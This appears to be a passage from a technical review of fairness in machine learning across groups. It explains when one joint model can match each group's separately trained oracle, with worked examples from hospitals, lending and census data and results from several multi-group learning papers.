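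In the basic method, the guarantee for every group depends on the size of the smallest, so extra cases from a large group don't improve it. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues multiply each group's excess loss by a factor that is larger for groups with more cases. The error for a group with n cases then falls at roughly 1/√n, unless that group is vastly larger than the smallest one. If one model is the best possible for every group, each group's excess loss falls towards zero at this rate. Otherwise, some excess loss remains however much data the developers collect.

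### An experiment with known optimal losses

Konti and colleagues also compared the objectives on their artificial patients. They knew the Bayes risks, so errors in the references could not distort the excess losses they reported. One design divided six tests among three groups, two each, with no overlap. The groups had 3,000, 3,000 and 100 patients, with Bayes risks of 1.01, 0.27 and 0.12. The smallest group therefore had the most informative tests, while predictions for one of the large groups could hardly be better than guessing.

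All the joint models had the same structure. Each group had its own encoder, a small neural network that converted the group's test results into eight numbers. A shared final layer, called the head, converted these numbers into class probabilities. Konti and colleagues trained the models on the same data for 1,000 steps and changed only the objective. They also trained a separate model for each group. The table gives the highest excess loss of any group, measured against the true Bayes risks and averaged over six runs. It includes a second design, with four groups that all recorded one common test.

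| Training | No shared test, 100 in smallest group | No shared test, 30 in smallest group | One test shared by all, 100 in smallest group | One test shared by all, 30 in smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.124 | 0.196 | 0.435 | 0.831 |
| Average loss | 0.289 | 0.620 | 0.531 | 0.929 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.270 | 0.460 | 0.508 | 0.672 |
| Worst-group excess loss | 0.124 | 0.195 | 0.387 | 0.653 |

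In the first column, the joint model trained on excess loss had the same worst result as the separate models, and the other two joint models did more than twice as badly. All three joint models had the same structure and amount of data but different objectives, so neither structure nor data can explain the gap. The gap is also unlikely to be chance, since by a rough calculation it is about three times its standard error. In the design with a shared test and 100 patients in the smallest group, the evidence is weaker because the excess-loss model's advantage over group DRO is only about 1.6 standard errors.

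That third column shows how group DRO goes wrong. It left the smallest group with an excess loss of 0.51 and the largest with 0.02. The smallest group's Bayes risk was 0.15, so its raw loss was about 0.66, while the largest group's was about 1.03. Group DRO therefore kept giving weight to the largest group, which had almost nothing left to gain. When the smallest group had only 30 patients, its raw loss was often the highest too, so both worst-group objectives favoured it and gave similar results.

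Konti and colleagues chose the noise levels to make the Bayes risks very different, which favours training on excess loss. On real data, the choice between the two worst-group objectives, group DRO and excess-loss training, mattered less. In the original EMBED groups, the highest excess loss was 2.587 after training on the average loss, 0.177 with group DRO and 0.165 with excess-loss training. In NHANES, where the groups' references are close together, the figures were 0.328, 0.275 and 0.264.

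The joint model can have the same worst-group excess loss as the separate models without matching every oracle. For example, the separate models might have excess losses of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.124 on the three groups, while the joint model has 0.02, 0.124 and 0.06. Both have a maximum of 0.124, but the joint model is 0.084 worse than the oracle on the second group and would fail the test at a tolerance of 0.02. Konti and colleagues published only the maxima for the design without shared tests, so their result is consistent with a match but doesn't establish one. Neither method reached the optimum, because 0.124 is the excess over the Bayes risk. It was only the best result the separate models achieved with their data and training.

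### What counts as one model

A program that reads a hospital's name and then runs that hospital's oracle would always pass the test. Few people would call it a joint model, but a neural network can do the same thing less visibly. Proposition 2 of Konti and colleagues shows how this can happen in networks with a separate encoder for each group and a shared head. The construction starts from separate models, each with its own encoder and head.

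1. **Bound the outputs.** There is some distance R such that every encoder's outputs lie within R of the origin.
2. **Move the groups apart.** Add a constant to each group's outputs, so that group 1 moves by 3R along one axis, group 2 by 6R, and so on. Each group now occupies its own region, and no two regions overlap.
3. **Combine the heads.** Build one head that recognizes the group from the region, subtracts the constant and applies that group's old head.

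The new network has a single head but makes exactly the same predictions as the separate models. The proof assumes the head can be any function, so a real head would have to be flexible enough to behave differently in each region.

In the experiment with artificial patients, the head was a single linear layer, which is too simple for this construction. The network could probably still contain a separate model for each group. If each encoder also ends in a linear layer, as is usual, training can adjust that layer to compensate for the group not having its own head. The network could then reproduce all the oracles at once, so there would be no real conflict between the groups.

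Without a conflict between groups, even the average loss would have led to a match if training had been perfect. It fell short because training was limited and the smallest group supplied only 100 of the 6,100 patients. Group DRO has a more basic fault. Once the noisy group reaches its lowest loss of 1.01, reducing the other groups' losses further below 1.01 does not improve the objective. The experiment is therefore a good comparison of objectives, but it provides little evidence about whether groups that compete for the same parameters can share a model.

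Counting parameters gives a first idea of how much a joint model shares across groups. For the original NHANES groups, Konti and colleagues' joint model had 30,800 parameters, and the three separate models had 35,100 together. For EMBED, the joint model had 275,700, the same as the separate models combined. Some duplication is unavoidable when groups record different tests, since each group needs its own input layer. But matching the oracles is much easier for a joint model about as large as all of them combined than for one no larger than a single oracle.

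To check whether the encoders place the groups in different regions, Konti and colleagues also measured the distance between groups in the encoders' outputs, in units of the outputs' overall standard deviation. It was 0.53 in NHANES, 1.08 in Fed-Heart and 0.78 in EMBED. When they added a penalty that pulls patients with the same outcome towards a common point, whatever their group, the distances fell to 0.03, 0.33 and 0.27. Overlapping regions make it harder for the head to treat each group separately, although the encoders remain separate. With the artificial patients, the same penalty made no clear difference to the highest excess loss under excess-loss training. In the design with no shared test and 100 patients in the smallest group, that loss was 0.116 with the penalty and 0.124 without it.

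A large enough joint model can contain a separate model for every group. Developers should therefore decide before the search how large the joint model may be and which of its parts may depend on the group, and report both decisions with the result.

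## When groups need different answers to the same input

A joint model can contain a separate model for each group only if it can tell the groups apart. For example, if hospitals A and B report the same blood test in different units, a reading of 8 might be normal at A and dangerous at B. A model given only the number has to make the same prediction for a patient with that reading at either hospital, so it will be wrong for at least one of them, however large it is or however long it is trained.

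Developers may leave group membership out of a model's inputs because nobody recorded it or because the law restricts its use. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the example of US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and is usually read to rule out using a different predictive model for each group. Yet the same credit record can imply different risks of default for different groups, partly because credit scores are a noisier signal for historically underserved groups.

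### The benefit of splitting

Wang and colleagues measure what groups lose when the model cannot see which group a case belongs to. Their benefit-of-splitting is the worst-group loss of the best group-blind model minus the worst-group loss of the best separate models:

benefit = min_f max_g L_g(f) − max_g min_f L_g(f).

The term before the minus sign uses a single group-blind model f for all groups, and the term after it uses each group's own best model. Wang and colleagues first assume that developers know the true data distribution and can use any function as a model.

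Let y_g(x) be the correct answer for group g at input x, which is the probability that the outcome occurs for a member of g with that input. The simplest loss that Wang and colleagues use is the average distance between the prediction f(x) and y_g(x) over the group's cases. A group's oracle can be y_g, so every oracle has a loss of zero and the benefit equals the worst-group loss of the best group-blind model.

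Suppose A and B have the same mix of inputs and agree on the correct answer for 80% of them. On the other 20%, the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Any prediction f(x) on a disputed input misses A's answer by 1 − f(x) and B's by f(x), which add up to 1. The two groups' losses therefore add up to at least 0.20 for any group-blind model, so the larger loss is at least 0.10. A model that predicts one half on every disputed input and the correct answer elsewhere has a loss of 0.10 on both groups, so the benefit of splitting is 0.10.

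Wang and colleagues also analyse squared distance and a logarithmic distance. These two equal the excess over the Bayes risk for ordinary squared error and log loss, so the benefit is the smallest tolerance at which a group-blind model could pass the oracle-matching test with unlimited data. The same disagreement gives a different number for each measure:

| Measure of loss | Always give A's answer: loss on A | Always give A's answer: loss on B | Predict one half: loss on each group |
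|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Squared distance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic distance | 0 | infinite | 0.14 |

With a tolerance of 0.06, the model that predicts one half passes under squared distance but fails under the other two losses. Developers should therefore set the tolerance for a particular loss.

Collecting more data does not reduce this kind of loss. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) proves this for a system that recommends items to a stream of users and learns from their ratings. In the simplest version of its example, two thirds of users value only one item, one third value only another, and the system can show each user one item. A system that knows each user's group satisfies everyone, while a group-blind system satisfies at most two thirds of users on average, however many ratings it has collected. Minority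 users get nothing of value if the group-blind system always shows the majority's item, and each group gets half of what it could have if the system picks at random with equal chances. The same reasoning applies to a language model whose users want different things, if nothing in their requests distinguishes them.

### Disagreement and overlap

In the case with a 20% disagreement, both groups had the same inputs. Usually an input is more common in one group than in the other, and the model can then favour the group that meets it more often. Let P_A(x) and P_B(x) be the shares of each group's cases that have input x. A lemma by Wang and colleagues, rewritten for a finite set of inputs, gives the benefit for absolute distance exactly:

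benefit = max_w Σ_x |y_A(x) − y_B(x)| · min(w · P_A(x), (1 − w) · P_B(x)), with w between 0 and 1.

The larger of the two groups' losses is at least their weighted average, w · L_A + (1 − w) · L_B. A model minimizes that average by giving each input the answer of whichever group has more weight there. That input then adds |y_A(x) − y_B(x)|, multiplied by the other group's smaller weight, to the average. The minimum average for each w is a lower limit on the worst-group loss, and a minimax theorem shows that the best group-blind model reaches the highest of these limits.

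An input adds to the benefit only if it occurs in both groups and they need different answers to it. Suppose the disputed inputs make up 20% of A's cases but only 5% of B's. The best group-blind model predicts 0.8 on them, which is closer to A's answer of 1 than to B's answer of 0. A's loss is 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 and B's is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the benefit falls from 0.10 to 0.04.

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues limits the benefit using averages that are easier to interpret. Let D_g be the average disagreement |y_A(x) − y_B(x)| over group g's inputs, and let S_g be the square root of the average squared disagreement. Let V be the total variation distance between the groups' inputs, which is 0 if the groups have the same mix of inputs and 1 if they have none in common. Then

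- benefit ≤ ½ · max(D_A, D_B),
- benefit ≤ min(S_A, S_B) · √(1 − V),
- benefit ≥ ½ · max_g (D_g − S_g · d_g),

where d_g is another measure of the distance between the groups' inputs, and is also zero when the mixes are the same.

If the groups have the same correct answers, D_g, S_g, and the benefit are all zero. One model can give those answers to every group, even if the groups' inputs are completely different.

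If the groups have the same mix of inputs, V and d_g are zero, and the upper and lower limits both equal half the average disagreement. The case with a benefit of 0.10 is an example. When the groups need opposite answers to every input, the benefit reaches its maximum of one half.

When the groups have no inputs in common, V is 1 and the benefit is again zero, however much their answers would conflict on a shared input. If A's laboratory only reported values below 20 and B's only reported values above 100, a single model could learn one rule for each range, because the input would identify the hospital.

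Developers rarely know the correct answers or the distributions, but they can estimate both. Wang and colleagues do this for the false error rate, the larger of a model's false positive and false negative rates. They train one classifier to predict the group from the input and two more to predict the outcome, one within each group. They then compute the benefit from these three classifiers by solving two small optimization problems, without training a group-blind model for the outcome. They tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 cases per group, where the true benefit rose from 0 to 0.5 as they rotated the groups' decision boundaries apart. Its estimates were closer to the true benefit than those from training group-blind and separate models with logistic regression, support vector machines or naive Bayes.

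An easier check is whether the model's probabilities are right for each group. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, the outcome occurs in 30% of the group's cases that the model rates at 30% risk. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, group-blind models were miscalibrated for subgroups when the outcome depended on the group among cases with the same input. Group-aware models were calibrated in every setting. Poor training can also cause miscalibration, so miscalibration can suggest that groups need different answers to the same input but doesn't prove it.

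### Conflicts that come from the model class

The benefit is zero for groups that share no inputs only because Wang and colleagues allow any function as a model. Their Example 1 shows what can happen when the model class is smaller. Each input is a single number x, which is normally distributed with mean −μ in group A and mean μ in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The correct answer is "yes" for group A when x is above −μ, and for group B when x is below μ.

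Suppose the developers may use only threshold rules, which output "yes" either above some cut-off or below one. Each group's oracle is such a rule and makes no errors. But any single threshold rule is wrong on at least half of one group's cases, B's if it outputs "yes" above the cut-off and A's if it outputs "yes" below. The benefit of splitting is therefore one half for every μ.

Now suppose the models may also use intervals. The rule "yes between −μ and μ" is wrong for A only when x is above μ, which is 2μ standard deviations above A's centre. It is wrong equally often for B, when x is below −μ. The table shows the lowest worst-group loss for each class of models.

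| μ | Total variation distance between the groups | Threshold rules | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00003 |

With w = ½, the exact formula gives the same values as the last column, so no group-blind model can do better than these intervals. At μ = 0, the groups have the same inputs and need opposite answers everywhere, so no group-blind model can avoid the conflict. At μ = 2, almost all of the conflict comes from the restriction to threshold rules. Developers who tried only thresholds would see a severe trade-off in both cases. They could distinguish the two cases by trying a richer class of models or by measuring how much the groups' inputs overlap.

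Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues covers restricted classes in general. Let f_A* and f_B* be the best models in the class for each group, and let M_g be the average distance between their predictions over group g's inputs. Then

- benefit ≤ min(M_A, M_B),
- benefit ≥ ½ · max(M_A, M_B) − V − 1.5 · (L_A* + L_B*).

The upper limit comes from using one group's best model for both groups, which raises the other group's loss by at most the disagreement between the two models. The lower limit is positive only when the groups' inputs are similar and their best models are accurate. If the two models disagree by 0.20, make no errors and the groups have the same inputs, the lower limit is 0.10. If each model has a loss of 0.02, it drops to 0.04, and if V is also 0.05, it is negative and rules nothing out. In Example 1 with μ = 2, the theorem allows any benefit from 0 to about ½, and the actual benefit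 depends on the model class.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a neural network with one layer of k sigmoid units, the benefit is at most the overlap-based limit in Theorem 1 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The proof uses a network to approximate an average of the two groups' answers, weighted by how common the input is in each group. When the groups have little overlap, this average is close to the right answer for both, so a large enough network can serve both well.

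They also looked for these patterns in 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. In each dataset, they used the first two-valued feature to define the groups and kept between 8,000 and 10,000 records per group to reduce the effect of limited data, which a finite-sample version of the theorem covers. They trained a separate logistic regression for each group and a group-blind one to minimize the worst-group loss, then repeated the experiment with decision trees of depth 7. For each dataset, they compared the benefit with estimates of the disagreement between the separate models and of the total variation distance between the groups' inputs.

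Splitting brought little benefit where the separate models nearly agreed. It helped a lot in the two datasets where the models disagreed strongly and the groups had similar inputs. In the remaining datasets, both the models and the inputs differed, so the theorem gives no prediction. Splitting always helped the logistic regressions noticeably in these datasets, but in some it did little for the trees. This is consistent with the idea that a richer model class can distinguish the groups by their inputs and so remove the conflict. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because changing the class also changed how much the separate models disagreed. The experiment also can't show how common such conflicts are in practice, because the groups were chosen arbitrarily, using the first two-valued column in each dataset.

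### Why the test compares each group

A benefit of zero means that every group matches its oracle if every oracle has a loss of zero, as when loss is the distance from the correct answer and the model class is unrestricted. With raw losses, or in a class too small to contain the correct answers, some groups may not match their oracles even when the benefit is zero, because the benefit compares only the highest losses, and these may belong to a group that no model can serve well.

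When the steady and noisy groups had to share one constant, minimizing the worst-group loss gave a highest loss of 0.25, the same as with separate models. The benefit of splitting is therefore zero, even though the steady group's loss is 0.16 higher than with its own model.

An average over the population can also hide a large loss on a small group. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting can reduce the average loss by at most the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the average disagreement on that group's inputs. With the 20% disagreement and only 10% of the cases from B, the reduction is at most 0.02, even though a model that always gives A's answer has a loss of 0.20 on B.

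Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, compare groups one by one. For each group, they subtract the group-aware model's loss from the group-blind model's loss, and they report the smallest of these gains. A negative number means that the group-aware model makes some group worse off. They cite a case in which adding age and sex to a sleep apnea classifier improved overall performance but increased errors for older women and younger men.

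The smallest gain shows whether a group-aware model harms any group. The oracle-matching test instead depends on the largest gap. In the example with one constant, the largest gap is 0.16 and the smallest is 0.

### How the inputs shape the frontier

Liang and colleagues describe the Pareto frontier between the best model for A and the best model for B. They consider algorithms that make a yes-or-no decision for each input, possibly at random. If any such rule is allowed, the frontier depends only on the inputs where the groups' best decisions differ. Developers can trace it by starting from A's best model and switching these inputs to B's best decision one at a time, beginning with the input that helps B most per unit of harm to A.

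Suppose there are two disputed inputs. Switching the answer to the first lowers group B's loss by 0.08 and raises group A's by 0.02. Switching the answer to the second lowers B's loss by 0.04 and raises A's by 0.06.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's decision on both inputs | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| B's decision on the first input only | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
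| B's decision on both inputs | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Switching the inputs in the opposite order would give intermediate losses of 0.26 and 0.34, which are worse for both groups than 0.22 and 0.30. The lowest worst-group excess is 0.032, which a model reaches by using B's decision always on the first input and 20% of the time on the other. So no group-blind model passes with a tolerance of 0.03, but at least one passes with a tolerance of 0.04.

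Liang and colleagues also consider people who want the groups' errors to be similar as well as low. They call the inputs group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both ends of the Pareto frontier, and group-balanced otherwise. With group-balanced inputs, people with these preferences have no reason to choose a model off the frontier. With group-skewed inputs, some may prefer a model that makes more errors on both groups because the gap between the groups' errors is smaller. Such a model is further from both groups' oracles, so it does worse on the oracle-matching test.

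Skew alone does not show that the groups conflict. If the same rule is best for both groups but A's outcomes are noisier, the two ends are the same point, and B has the lower error there. One model then matches both oracles even though the groups' errors differ.

Liang and colleagues found something close to this in the records of 48,784 patients from a study of a healthcare algorithm. They trained one random forest on Black patients and another on White patients to predict who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. Neither model used the patient's race as an input. The researchers then measured each model's error rate on both groups.

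| Model trained on | Error on Black patients | Error on White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| White patients | 0.049 | 0.018 |

The model trained on Black patients has an error rate on White patients within 0.001 of their oracle's, so with a tolerance of 0.002 it would pass for both groups. The model trained on White patients would fail, because its error rate on Black patients is 0.007 above their oracle's. However, even a serious conflict could change the error rate for White patients very little, since a rule that predicts low need for everybody is wrong for only about 2% of them.

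In a second dataset, with 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, Liang and colleagues predicted who would return to hospital and compared women with men. Each group's own model had an error rate of 0.393 on that group and at most 0.001 higher on the other. These error rates are high, but they don't come from a trade-off between women and men, so a different compromise between the groups would not lower them.

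Liang and colleagues also prove that the trade-off between the groups' errors disappears if the model can use group membership. When they allowed a separate linear model for each group in these two datasets, the lowest achievable errors hardly changed. Hiding the patient's race or sex had therefore barely reduced accuracy for either group, at least among linear models.

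## Overlapping groups and when one predictor can serve them all

If the input identifies each case's group and no case belongs to two groups, a model can always match the oracles by using the oracle for each case's group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, point out that the difficulty starts when groups intersect. For example, a woman over 70 at hospital A belongs to three groups, whose oracles may make different predictions for her.

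Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, give a small numerical example of such a disagreement. Its numbers could describe a hospital that shares a model with a clinic for people over 70. The two groups are the hospital's patients and the over-70s, and there are three equally common kinds of patient:

- hospital patients under 70, of whom half have a complication;
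- hospital patients over 70, of whom two thirds have one;
- clinic patients, all over 70, of whom none has one.

Suppose each oracle must be a constant rule, which predicts a complication either for everyone or for nobody. The hospital's oracle predicts complications for everyone, because 58% of its patients have one, while the over-70s' oracle predicts them for nobody, because only a third of over-70s have one. The two oracles therefore disagree about the hospital's over-70s, who belong to both groups.

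| Complication predicted for | Error rate, hospital | Error rate, over-70s |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Nobody | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Hospital patients only | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Neither constant comes close to both oracles, but the rule in the last row matches the hospital's oracle and makes half as many errors on the over-70s as the over-70s' oracle. The rule can do better than an oracle because, unlike a constant, it can make different predictions for the hospital's over-70s and the clinic's.

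### The goal

Rothblum and Yona call the general problem multi-group agnostic learning. The developers choose a collection of groups G, which may overlap, and a benchmark class H of rules. They look for one predictor f such that

L_g(f) ≤ min_{h in H} L_g(h) + ε for every group g in G.

"Agnostic" means that H need not contain a perfect rule for any group. The condition is the same as in the oracle-matching test, where each group's reference is the best loss in H on that group, except that f may come from outside H.

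The guarantee depends on both choices. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate against a group could fill H with rules that are bad for that group, or delete the features that define it. A predictor could then meet the condition and still serve the group badly.

### Losses that always allow it

A loss is compatible if some predictor meets this condition for every choice of groups, benchmark class, data distribution and tolerance. Any loss that is an average over individual cases is compatible, including the error rate, squared error and log loss. For these losses, one predictor gives each input the answer with the lowest expected loss for that input. Because a group's loss is the average over its members, no other predictor can have a lower loss on any group. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, note that this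 property defines the Bayes optimal predictor, the one that reaches the Bayes risk.

A weighted sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate is not compatible. Rothblum and Yona credit Blum and Lykouris with a counterexample for the plain average of the two rates. Changing the complication rates in the hospital and clinic example gives another. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and complications occur in none of the hospital's under-70s, half of its over-70s and all of the clinic's patients. The model predicts correctly for the under-70s and the clinic's patients, but it must give the same prediction for all of the hospital's over-70s because their records look the same.

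| Prediction for hospital over-70s | Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complication | Hospital | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Complication | Over-70s | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No complication | Hospital | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| No complication | Over-70s | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The best prediction for one group is the worst for the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the two groups' average losses always add up to 0.67. At least one group's loss is therefore 0.33 or more, which is 0.17 above its lowest possible loss. There would be no conflict under the ordinary error rate, since either prediction is wrong for half of these patients.

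The conflict arises because a mistake's effect on a group's error rates depends on how many patients in the group have complications and how many don't. The hospital has 50 patients with complications and 150 without, so each missed complication adds 1/50 to its false negative rate, while each false alarm adds 1/150 to its false positive rate. The over-70s include 150 patients with complications and 50 without, so for them a missed complication adds 1/150 and a false alarm adds 1/50.

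Rothblum and Yona prove that, provided every case taken alone has one best prediction, a loss is compatible exactly when it avoids this kind of dependence. Developers must always be able to find a best predictor by looking at each case separately, using only its features and its probability of the outcome. Calibration error meets this condition, although it is not an average over cases, because a predictor that outputs the true probabilities is calibrated on every group. A loss that combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently may not meet it. For example, predicting "no" for a patient may avoid the penalty in a group with many similar patients who need a "no", but would just be an error in a group without them.

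### Building the predictor as a list

Nobody knows the Bayes optimal predictor, so its existence is little help to developers. Tosh and Hsu (2021, *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*) and Globus-Harris and colleagues independently found a simple way to build a predictor that meets the condition. The method works for losses that are averaged over cases and lie between 0 and 1.

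1. **Start with one rule.** Take the rule in H with the lowest average loss over all cases.
2. **Look for a shortfall.** Search for a group g and a rule h in H whose loss on g is lower than the current predictor's by at least the tolerance.
3. **Add the rule at the front.** If there is such a pair, put "if the case is in g, use h" at the front of the list. All other cases go to the old predictor.
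4. **Repeat.** Stop when the search finds no such pair.

With the original complication rates and a tolerance of 0.05, the list starts with "no complication", which is wrong for 39% of all patients. For the hospital's patients, always predicting a complication is wrong 42% of the time instead of 58%, so the developers add "if at the hospital, predict a complication". This gives the rule in the last row of the first table. Neither constant prediction now improves on that rule for either group, so the procedure stops after one change.

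The search always stops, because every change lowers the average loss over all cases. A change affects only the cases in g and lowers their average loss by at least the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05 and every group contains at least 10% of the cases, each change lowers the overall loss by at least 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The overall loss is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/0.005 = 200 changes. From a starting loss of 0.39, there can be at most 77. When the search ends, no rule in H has a loss at least the tolerance below the list's on any group, which is the goal.

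The order of the entries matters. If "if over 70, predict no complication" came first, the hospital's error rate would be 0.58 again. Developers cannot always determine a good order from only the size of each group and the loss of each rule on it. Tosh and Hsu construct two situations in which these numbers are the same, but any list leaves some group at least 0.125 above its best loss in one of them. The algorithm avoids this problem by measuring the loss of the whole current list before each change.

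A majority vote among the oracles of all the groups a case belongs to is an unreliable substitute. Tosh and Hsu prove that it works when every group has a perfect rule, because perfect rules cannot disagree about a case they share, but it can fail otherwise. In their example with three groups and two rules, every possible vote leaves some group's error rate more than 0.25 above its best.

A change can also undo part of an earlier group's gain. The final list would still be within the tolerance of the best rule in H for that group, but an earlier version might have served its members better. To prevent this, Globus-Harris and colleagues keep the old versions and check after each change whether any of them does clearly better on a group already in the list. If one does, they add "if in this group, use that version" at the front. These repairs also lower the overall loss, so their number is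 limited in the same way.

The method was designed for "bias bounties", in which outsiders earn rewards for finding groups that a model serves badly. Participants must submit both the group and a better rule for it, and the developers check on held-out data that the rule lowers the loss.

### The list may lie outside the benchmark class

The finished predictor usually falls outside H. In the hospital example, H contains two constants, and the list is neither. If H contains linear models, the list is a set of linear models with instructions for choosing among them. When a group appears more than once, only its entry nearest the front matters, so a basic list for ten groups needs at most eleven rules. Together, those rules can still have eleven times as many parameters as a single rule.

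The algorithm therefore doesn't show that a fixed architecture can match the oracles. A hospital that has to use a single logistic regression may face a trade-off between groups, even though a list of logistic regressions would match the oracles. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that trade-offs remain within a fixed class and get worse as developers add groups. Their method avoids these trade-offs by letting the model class grow with every change. A large neural network might be able to represent the same list, but it would still have to learn that list in training.

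In theory, overlap alone cannot cause a failed match if the loss is an average over cases and the model has access to group membership. Under those conditions, some predictor serves every group at least as well as that group's oracle, however much the oracles disagree. The model needs this access when it is used as well as during training. If membership is hidden, groups that need different answers to the same input can still conflict.

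### How much data the guarantees need

With a limited sample, a rule may seem to improve on the list for a group only by chance. Tosh and Hsu prove that the list works with enough data, but in their general bound the number of cases grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes eight times as many cases. Another of their bounds for the same list grows as 1/ε² multiplied by roughly the number of groups, so it can require fewer cases when there are few groups.

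Tosh and Hsu also give a method that needs only about 1/ε² training cases for any finite collection of groups. It treats each pair of a group and a rule as an expert that is "awake" only for cases in that group. It goes through the training cases one at a time, giving more weight to experts that predict well while awake. To predict a new case, it picks a stage of this process at random, then randomly picks one of the experts awake for that case according to their weights at that stage. The resulting predictor is much harder to inspect than a list.

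When groups are nested, like women within an age band within a state, a simple decision tree achieves the same 1/ε² growth. In *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, Deng and Hsu (2024) tested such a tree on twelve US census datasets and found it consistently at least as accurate as the list.

Three papers from 2026 show when less data is enough. Ardeshir and colleagues study the case where every group has a perfect rule in H. They look for a predictor that agrees with some rule from H on each group and makes no errors on the training data. If the collection of groups is not too complex, the number of cases needed grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, even with infinitely many groups. However, finding such a predictor is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every input.

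Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) tighten this result in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning*, also for groups with perfect rules. If someone fixes the group to be tested without seeing the training sample, the expected error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training cases. If the predictor has to do well on all groups at once, a rate of (log n)/n is sometimes unavoidable. This can happen with many small, separate groups, because the sample has to include cases from nearly all of them, and reaching the last few can take many more cases.

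Perfect rules are rare in medicine, but Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) show in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that excess loss can fall as 1/n without them, apart from logarithmic factors. For yes-or-no predictions, this holds for a group if one rule in H gives the likelier answer for every case in it, and that answer is always more likely than the alternative by at least a fixed margin. The over-70s in the first example don't meet this condition, because no constant gives the likelier answer for both the hospital's patients and the clinic's. Developers don't have to know which groups qualify, since the same predictor keeps the slower 1/√n guarantee for the others.

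Sun and colleagues also consider the obvious shortcut of fitting a separate rule to every combination of group memberships. They prove that this approach performs poorly when there are many groups. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with few cases. With the method based on experts, the number of groups affects the bound only through its logarithm, and no method can improve on this dependence in general.

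These results describe how the need for data grows, not how many patients a hospital should recruit. For ten groups of at least 10% each, 1,000 candidate rules and a tolerance of 0.05, the general bound for the list is about 500 billion cases for 95% confidence. The census experiments suggest that far fewer are enough in practice.

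## What a match shows and what a failure leaves open

The list-building algorithms come with a proof that a suitable predictor exists. Developers who have to use a particular architecture usually have no such proof, so they search for a joint model that comes close to every group's reference. Finding one proves that such a model exists and shows that the loss one group suffered under an earlier joint model was not a necessary result of serving the others. If they find none, they know only that this search, with its particular objectives, inputs, model sizes and training runs, failed.

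Lawyers make a similar argument about discrimination in the United States, where a firm can defend an algorithm that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the business needs it. Black, Koepke and Kim (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this defence makes little sense if the firm could, with reasonable effort, find an equally accurate model with less disparate effect. One such model is enough to defeat the claim of necessity, but a firm that has found none still has to show that it searched properly.

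### What a match depends on

A joint model can match the oracles simply because the oracles were poorly trained. Suppose the developers at hospitals A and B had stopped training the oracles too early and recorded losses of 0.30 and 0.40 instead of 0.22 and 0.30. The original joint model with equal weights has those same losses, so it would have matched both oracles, even though both hospitals could have had much better predictions.

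Such weak oracles are common enough to matter. Xin and colleagues warn that researchers can make gains appear large by tuning the competing models too little. *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) gives an example that uses images of two overlapping handwritten digits, with a separate model trained to recognize each digit. Better tuning raised the accuracy of these single-task models from the published 0.91 and 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.91. A joint model that matched the published values would be 2 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the tuned models.

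Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial compares a new drug with an established one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial with too little sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are. The most direct check is to give some patients a placebo and see whether the established drug beats it. Similarly, an oracle can be compared with a constant predictor. At the Swiss hospital studied by Konti and colleagues, the selected candidates did about as well as a constant guess, so a joint model could match them without learning anything about individual patients.

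The oracles and the joint model should also work under the same constraints, including inputs, model size and tuning effort. If the developers give only the joint model a new blood test, it may match the oracles because of the test even though the groups still conflict. They should retrain the oracles with the test before comparing. The oracles don't need the field that names the laboratory, because its value is the same in every case from A that A's oracle uses. If the oracles have an advantage, a match still counts because the joint model has matched a harder reference, but a failure is less informative.

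Developers should score both sides on the same held-out cases with the same loss. A fault in the scoring can be much larger than the tolerance. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, a 2026 audit, examines models whose inputs give away the outcome they are meant to predict. It set its margin at 0.005 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the effect of the leakage was about ten times that. If a leak of that size helped only the joint model, it could hide an equally large shortfall.

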